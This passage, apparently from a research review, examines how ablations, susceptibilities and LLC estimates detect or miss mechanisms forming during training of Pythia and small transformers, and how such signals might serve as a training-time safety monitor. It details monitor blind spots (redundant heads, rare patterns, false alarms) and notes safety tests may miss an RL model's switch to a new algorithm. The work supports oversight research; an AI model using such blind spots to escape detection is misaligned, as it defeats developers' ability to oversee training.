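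Something similar happens in the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Ji and colleagues removed that layer's eight attention heads one at a time and then all together, and measured how well the model closed nested brackets. They used the contrast, which is the model's score for the correct closing bracket minus its score for a wrong one.

| Training step | Drop in contrast, all eight heads removed | Sum of the eight single-head drops |
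|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 27,000 | 2.38 | −0.06 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing the whole group of heads eliminates most of the intact model's contrast of 3.55, but the effects of removing each head alone add up to almost nothing. These effects total only 0.46 even when we ignore their signs, so the small sum isn't due to helpful and harmful heads cancelling out. By the end of training the heads are much less redundant, but the intact model's contrast is almost unchanged at 3.54. The reorganisation of the computation therefore can't be detected from the intact model's scores at those two checkpoints.

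Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the summed Fisher trace of the eight heads, which describes the geometry of their weights, have a partial rank correlation of 0.71 with changes in their summed single-ablation effects, measured by KL divergence. The correlation with changes in the joint effect, measured by contrast, is only 0.03. Using different measures exaggerates the gap. When both effects are measured by contrast, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their 95% intervals overlap. The Fisher trace isn't a susceptibility, but susceptibilities also come from varying one component at a time, so they should miss the joint effect too.

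Joint ablation reveals this kind of mechanism, but researchers have to know which components to remove together. The model has 144 heads and MLPs, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly 4 trillion sets of eight. Removing all the heads in a layer, or all the heads with similar attention patterns, is a more practical start. Ji and colleagues tried a geometric measure of how changing one component alters the model's response to another. Over training, its correlation with the interactions found by ablating pairs was only about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

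The result of a joint ablation also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. In a separate test on the final model, setting the outputs of all eight heads to zero lowered the contrast by 1.78, but replacing them with their average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. For these artificial strings, later layers depend mostly on the heads' usual output and little on information about the particular string. On brackets in natural text, the two drops were 2.28 and 1.69, so information about the particular text mattered much more.

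### Inputs missing from the sample

A mechanism that the model uses only on rare inputs may have no row in the susceptibility matrix. If a pattern occurs once in a million tokens, the chance that a random sample of 780,000 tokens doesn't contain it is

(1 − 0.000001)^780,000 ≈ 0.46.

Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a pattern that occurs once per million tokens would have appeared about 300,000 times, which could be enough for the models to learn it.

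Gordon and colleagues discard sets of fewer than 20 tokens, so a single row isn't enough to find a group. A pattern has to occur about once in 40,000 tokens to have an even chance of appearing at least 20 times in the sample. For a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens, the same chance would require a sample of nearly 20 million tokens, and the examples would still have to be distinguishable from the other tokens.

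These figures assume that the sample has the same mixture of text as the data in which we count the pattern. But Gordon and colleagues sampled equally from 13 subsets of the Pile, whatever each subset's share of the training data. If a pattern occurs only in emails, once in every million email tokens, the chance of missing it is 94%. They can't find a pattern that occurs only in other parts of the Pile.

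The columns of the matrix are also a problem because they are based on the rise in average loss. A disturbance that raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in a million raises the average by only 0.000002 nats. A head that serves only a pattern this rare would therefore seem to do almost nothing, even if the right tokens were added to the matrix. The researchers would also have to measure the head's effect on text where the pattern is common.

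Ablation is a better way to search for rare patterns because it needs only one pass through the text per component. Researchers could remove each head in turn, run the model on a much larger collection of text, and examine the tokens whose loss rises most. This would still miss redundant heads and any patterns absent from that text.

### Computation with no net effect on the loss

Two components can also cancel each other. Suppose the output is g(a, b) = 1 + a − b, and again both strengths are 1 in the trained model. The correct output is 1 for both f and g.

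| | Redundant heads, f | Cancelling heads, g |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the trained model | 1 | 1 |
| Output without the first head | 1 | 0 |
| Output without the second head | 1 | 2 |
| Output without either | 0 | 1 |
| Curvature of the loss when only the first head varies | 0 | 1 |

If the cancelling heads grow at the same rate during training, the loss curve stays flat. Joint ablation misses them too. Single ablations and single-head susceptibilities can detect them, so none of these measurements is enough for both cases.

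In the Pythia bracket circuit, each of the last three MLPs partly opposes other components by writing evidence against the correct closing bracket. When Ji and colleagues removed the part of one MLP's output that affects the choice of bracket, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The loss curve shows only the combined effect of these MLPs and the components they oppose.

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. A linear probe could recover the current nesting depth from the Pythia model's activations before the model was trained (R² = 0.86), so a successful probe doesn't show that the model has learned to compute or use depth.

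Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, tested this by erasing the direction that a probe had found. In a transformer trained to add 16-bit binary numbers, a probe could read the next bit of the first number, but erasing that direction had no effect on the loss. In a model trained on 32-bit numbers, erasing the corresponding direction raised the loss from nearly zero to 0.79. Information that is important in one model can therefore be apparently unused in another.

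If the model doesn't use the information in any prediction, the signals are correct not to include it. But the 16-bit model might contain a second copy in another direction, in which case erasing one copy would be like removing one of the redundant heads. Researchers could check by fitting a new probe after the erasure and also erasing whatever it finds.

### Structure that forms before the loss falls

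A loss curve shows when a mechanism starts to improve predictions, which may be long after it starts to form. An early example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly does well on new ones. According to Naidu and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a measure computed from the weights of a network learning modular arithmetic improved before this jump.

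Later work found hidden progress without prior memorisation. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add each number in a list to the one before it, modulo 17. The model soon learned the first answer, which is a copy of the first number. The loss then barely moved between about steps 50 and 150, while a growing share of the head's attention went to the numbers needed for each sum.

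They also intervened to test whether attention delayed the drop. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final values and retrained the rest of the model, there was no significant plateau. Giving the model its final MLP instead didn't help. The head's gradual progress was therefore a cause of the later drop.

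Naidu and colleagues looked for intermediate results instead of attention patterns. In several of their tasks, probes could read some of these results while the loss was still flat. In the 16-bit addition model, for example, the carries for the early digits became readable before the loss dropped. Erasing the carry direction raised the loss from nearly zero to 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. However, they ran this ablation on a model that had already learned to add, so it shows that the carry matters after the drop but doesn't show that the model used it earlier. Many of the features probes found during the flat stretch became harder to read after the drop, so some may have belonged to a temporary solution.

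Susceptibilities from a checkpoint on the plateau could miss the same structure. If later layers don't yet use a head's new attention pattern, changing that pattern has little effect on any token's loss. Attention scores and probes can detect the structure, but only if researchers know what to look for. Gopalani and Hu had to know which positions were correct, and Naidu and colleagues had to know which intermediate results to probe for. These measurements are therefore useful for finding when an already known mechanism formed. Gopalani and Hu also saw some of the plateau's other symptoms, including repetitive outputs, early in the training of Pythia and another language model, but these don't identify a particular mechanism.

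Other mechanisms form so gradually that the loss curve has no distinct drop that could be dated. If a token's loss falls by 0.5 nats at a steady rate over 100,000 steps, the change between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart is only 0.005 nats, and a fitted sigmoid has no meaningful centre. The Pythia model's bracket matching improves gradually over training and reaches an accuracy of only 59.5%. When heads were ablated one at a time on an easier version of the task, a different head had the largest effect at each of steps 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. All three heads were in the same layer. Repeating the ablations at each checkpoint reveals this succession, which a single learning time would hide.

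### Limits of resolution

The susceptibility matrix for Pythia-14M has 32 columns, and the model may have many more mechanisms than that. If it does, different combinations of mechanisms can produce the same row. Suppose mechanism P uses heads 1 and 2, Q uses heads 3 and 4, R uses heads 1 and 3, and S uses heads 2 and 4. A token that depends equally on P and Q responds to all four heads, and so does a token that depends equally on R and S. No clustering algorithm can separate the two tokens using those four columns.

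One head may also serve several mechanisms. *Beyond Components* (2025) argues that researchers should treat heads and MLPs as combinations of subfunctions that operate along perpendicular directions. Researchers could compute susceptibilities this way by letting only some of a head's directions vary at a time and giving each set of directions its own column. But Baker and colleagues estimated a cost of $5,000 per checkpoint for the heads of Pythia-1.4B, so dividing each head into ten parts would raise the cost to about $50,000. Patching or erasing one direction in a head's output costs far less, but the researcher has to choose the direction.

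These signals can also miss mechanisms in components that the measurement leaves out. Most of Kreer and colleagues' language experiments vary only the attention weights, but 10 of the 26 components in the Pythia bracket circuit are MLPs. If two groups of tokens depend on the same heads but different MLPs, varying only the heads may not distinguish them. Ablating the MLPs would show whether a group depends on them.

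Loss curves do not separate mechanisms that form together. In the addition model that Kangaslahti and colleagues studied, the raw curves did not reveal the carries. Widely spaced checkpoints make the problem worse. If two sudden changes occur 300 steps apart and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, there is a 70% chance that both fall in the same interval. A temporary structure that lasts 400 steps has a 60% chance of falling entirely between checkpoints. Researchers can restart training from the checkpoint before an interval and save more often, but they first need a reason to examine that interval.

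### Groups without a mechanism

The opposite error is to group tokens that don't share a mechanism. An obvious cause is that the tokens are identical. Of the 12 groups that Gordon and colleagues highlight in their main plot of Pythia-14M, seven consist of a single token in different contexts. Some of these groups may have their own mechanism, but occurrences of the same token can also respond alike because they share the weights that set the token's score in the last layer. Frequency has a similar effect on loss curves, since models tend to learn equally common tokens at about the same time.

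A shared response to noise may also produce clusters, perhaps including some of the 288 that Gordon and colleagues found when they sampled without the loss. The first principal component accounted for 87% of the variance in that analysis, up from 71% in the original, so the components' responses were more alike. One of the noise-only clusters contained the start of closing HTML tags, but none contained the start of opening tags, which the original analysis had separated. The noise still acts on a trained model and can reveal something about how it works, so we can't conclude that 288 of the original 510 clusters are false. An untrained model would be a better control.

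Sampling error can create groups of tokens even when every true susceptibility is zero. If two tokens' losses have a correlation of 0.9 across the draws but are independent of every head's measured quantity, the errors in their estimated susceptibilities will also have a correlation of about 0.9, and their rows will look alike. Estimating the rows from separate chains avoids this.

Ablation can test whether a group has a mechanism of its own. If removing each head in turn affects the group no more than it affects other tokens of the same type and frequency, either the group has no such mechanism or the mechanism has a backup. Researchers should try removing several heads together before they discard the group.

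## Using the signals as a warning during training

Most of the measurements described so far come from finished training runs, but a developer could also take them during training, as a warning that the model is learning something new. One argument for this, from Ji and colleagues, is that a program can measure every component at every checkpoint, whereas researchers work out circuits by hand. If the measurements showed when and where a mechanism was forming, researchers would know which checkpoints and components to study.

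*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) argues that during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, the model may switch to a very different algorithm instead of refining the one it has. Safety tests from before the switch could then be misleading, and if both algorithms behave the same way in the tests, the tests would not reveal the switch.

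### What a monitor would do

At each checkpoint, a monitoring program would:

1. Compute the loss on a fixed set of tokens and extend each token's loss curve.
2. Draw nearby weights and compute the susceptibilities.
3. Compare them with the previous checkpoint's, and flag any token group with no earlier counterpart and any component that changed unusually fast.
4. Pass the flagged groups and components on for ablation or patching.

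The researchers have to fix the tokens in advance. Otherwise, a new group might appear only because the text changed. They also need a fixed scale for each column of the susceptibility matrix. If they standardise the columns separately at every checkpoint, a head whose susceptibilities all double will look unchanged.

The sampler settings are harder to keep constant across checkpoints, because the same settings can disturb an early checkpoint, with its smaller weights, more than a late one. Researchers could instead adjust the settings at each checkpoint until the model's predictions change by a set amount, but the adjustment could itself shift the estimates.

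Setting the thresholds requires knowing how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. Repeating the sampling and clustering at a single checkpoint shows this variation. If a typical group keeps 80% of its tokens from one repetition to the next, then a group that keeps 75% between two checkpoints should not trigger a warning.

### Changes that researchers already knew about

The easiest use of a signal is to mark a known change after the fact. The stages found from LLC curves in small transformers are one example, and Elliott and colleagues provide another. They trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They measured performance by regret, the gap between the model's expected reward and the best possible expected reward.

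Many of the models learned in three phases, and regret fell sharply between them. The table gives the average LLC estimates for 23 models, from the first version of the study, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Phase | What the mouse does | LLC, cheese placed as in training | LLC, cheese always in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 31 (3) | 45 (6) |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 107 (16) | 103 (34) |
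| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 562 (40) | 246 (149) |

The last column shows whether the LLC can reveal a change that performance doesn't. When the cheese is in the corner, the policies in phases 2 and 3 both take a shortest path to it, so both have zero regret, but the average LLC more than doubles between them.

For a single model, this would be an unreliable warning. If the estimates followed a bell curve, a threshold of 175 would wrongly flag about 2% of phase 2 estimates and miss about a third of phase 3 estimates. The first version of the study reported the result in its abstract, but a later version moved it to an appendix. There, Elliott and colleagues say the change is "frequently visible" as a spike or a change of slope. They add that the estimates vary much more than those made with the cheese placed as in training, and suggest that better sampler settings might help.

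Anyone who moved the cheese away from the corner would also have noticed the change, because the mouse started going to the cheese. The result is therefore most relevant to situations developers can't test or haven't thought of.

Hitchcock and colleagues found a similar match in a transformer that predicts the motion of identical round particles in a box. Collisions are the difficult part. For each state x of the box, they computed the total collision force ψ(x). They then measured how the model would respond if states with strong collisions had more weight in the data:

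χ = −Cov_w( L(w), Cov_x( ψ(x), ℓ(x, w) ) ).

The inner covariance is between the collision force and the model's error ℓ across states. The outer covariance is between the inner covariance and the average error L across the sampled weights. The result is negative if the disturbances that raise L most also tend to concentrate the errors in states with strong collisions.

When only the attention heads varied, χ was positive early in training. It turned negative just as the error on colliding particles was falling rapidly, which suggests that the heads had become important for handling collisions. χ stayed flat when all the weights varied, so a monitor that tracked χ only for the whole model would have missed the change.

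Hitchcock and colleagues chose the collision force because they already knew what the model had to learn. They point out that tracking more quantities takes little extra computation, since the same weight samples can be used for all of them. A monitor could track dozens of quantities, but someone would have to think of each one. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically study whether the result depends on the sampler settings.

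### Does the signal move first?

To serve as a warning, the signal has to cross its threshold before ordinary tests detect the change. In both studies, the signal and performance changed together.

The theory gives little reason to expect more. An LLC describes the solution that the model has now, and Elliott and colleagues predict that it will rise during a transition, not before one. They do derive the amount of data n\* at which the Bayesian posterior should switch from a simpler solution to a better one:

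n\* / log n\* = (increase in LLC) / (decrease in regret).

If the LLC increases by 455, as it does between phases 2 and 3, and regret decreases by 0.05, a value made up for illustration, then n\* is about 105,000 episodes. A researcher couldn't use this calculation as a forecast, because it requires the LLC and regret of the next solution before the model has found that solution.

In fact, the training settings alone gave a good estimate of when the first transition happened. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of steps before it as

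−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

where α is the share of episodes in which the cheese could be anywhere, and γ sets how much value a reward keeps with each step of delay. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. The largest error was 9.1%. They fitted the formula to the same runs, so it may do worse on new ones, but a monitor would have to beat simple predictions like this to be worth its cost.

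Evidence from language models is mixed. Hoogland and colleagues saw future induction heads start to work with previous-token heads before the outputs measurably changed, but they knew which heads to examine. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with repeated random sequences, the heads' attention scores would have given an earlier warning than the correlations between losses.

Analysing a finished run can also make a signal seem to give earlier warning than it would have during training. Suppose a signal jumps at step 10,000, and a researcher smooths it by averaging over the 2,000 steps on either side of each point. The smoothed curve starts to rise at step 8,000, but only because it includes measurements from later steps. Sigmoid fits have the same problem, since the centre of a drop isn't clear until much of the drop is over. A fair test would use only the checkpoints available at each step.

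The choice of behavioural test also matters, because a test that counts only completely correct answers may show no improvement until long after the loss on the relevant tokens has started to fall. A susceptibility that changes before the test score does may still change later than the loss.

### Changes that nobody expected

A monitor would be most valuable if it could reveal a change that nobody had thought to test for. The best example so far comes from the 3-million-parameter transformer, where the falling LLCs of some first-layer heads led researchers to discover that those heads had taken on a new role. The spacing fin that Wang and colleagues found in the same model was also unexpected.

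People made both discoveries by examining saved checkpoints after training and noticing the pattern. An automatic rule might have missed it. For example, a rule that looked for separate clusters might have detected the spacing tokens in only two of the four training runs.

Monitoring throughout training could also catch structures that disappear before the end. An audit of the final model could miss a temporary solution, even if it affected what the model learned next. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studies such structures. Elliott and colleagues cite it among studies of how training moves between kinds of solution as the balance between loss and complexity changes.

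### False alarms

Ji and colleagues measured 144 components at 154 checkpoints, which gives 22,176 readings. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it will raise about 222 false alarms, or between one and two per checkpoint. If the run contains ten real changes and the monitor catches them all, only about 4% of its alarms will be real. Checking 510 token groups at each checkpoint with the same error rate would add about 785 more false alarms.

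A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of 2.3 standard deviations gives a 1% error rate, while limiting the whole run to one expected false alarm requires a threshold of 3.9. A real change that shifts a reading by 4 standard deviations would cross the first threshold 95% of the time but the second only about 53%.

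The monitor could instead require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would leave about two false alarms among the 22,176 readings. But it would delay every warning by one checkpoint and miss structures that last for only one checkpoint.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because the components tend to change together. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the Fisher trace of every component fell, typically by a factor of 9.4, then rose again late in training. The median rank correlation between pairs of these curves was 0.91. A simple threshold could therefore flag most of the model at once. Subtracting the median change across components would prevent this, but it would also hide any real change that affected most of them.

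A correct warning can still point to the wrong component. A component's Fisher trace depends on its own weights, the inputs it receives and how later components use its output. Ji and colleagues attributed 21% of the changes in the trace to the component's own weights, 35% to earlier weights and 44% to later weights. A flagged head may therefore have barely changed, so the researchers would also need to examine the components before and after it.

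The measurements may also depend on the kind of text. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with ranking them by the effect of ablation on artificial bracket strings. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

### The cost of one checkpoint

With the settings Gordon and colleagues used for Pythia-14M, a full susceptibility matrix needs 400 draws for each of its 32 columns and another 400 in which all the weights vary, or 13,200 draws in total. Each draw takes at least one forward and backward pass on a batch of text to move the weights, then a forward pass over the sample to record the losses. The sample has 780,000 tokens, so the full matrix requires about 10.3 billion token losses.

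Pythia trains on about 2.1 billion tokens between checkpoints. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so recording the losses would take about 1.6 times as much computation as that training, not counting the sampler's steps.

A sample of 20,000 tokens would reduce this overhead to about 4%. But a pattern that occurs once in a thousand tokens would appear only about 20 times, which is the smallest group that Gordon and colleagues accept. The relative overhead also rises with the number of components. For the 410 columns of Pythia-1.4B, even 20,000 tokens would add about 52% to the training compute.

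Monitoring reinforcement learning can take a lot of computation, even with a single number for the whole model. For one LLC estimate, Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, for a total of 30,000 rounds of forward and backward passes and 144 million episodes. The shortest path from a random square to a random piece of cheese averages about seven moves, so the estimate takes at least a billion moves. Training runs in the first version of the study ended after about 5 billion moves.

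Ablation is an alternative that takes much less compute. Ablating each of 144 components takes 144 forward passes over the sample and no sampling. Like susceptibilities, ablation can miss redundant components. A developer could run ablations at every checkpoint and do the sampling only at those where something had changed.

### How to test a monitor

In the grid, particle and spacing studies, the researchers compared signals from runs that had already finished. In a proper test, researchers would fix the alarm rule first. They could use a few pilot runs to choose the tokens, sampler settings and thresholds, then train new models from other random seeds. They would record every alarm before looking at the behavioural tests, and compare the alarms with those from simpler methods, such as tracking the loss on the same tokens or ablating each component.

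Some of the new runs should lack the change that the monitor is meant to detect. Wang and Murfet's retraining experiments provide a way to produce such runs. When they gave zero weight to the tokens that depend on induction, induction heads almost never formed. A monitor for induction should raise an alarm in ordinary runs but not in these.

A monitor that works in a small model might not work in a large one. The largest models listed in Ji and colleagues' survey of these methods are a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. Larger models usually have more components, so they would produce more readings. The monitor would then need a lower error rate per reading to keep the number of false alarms the same.
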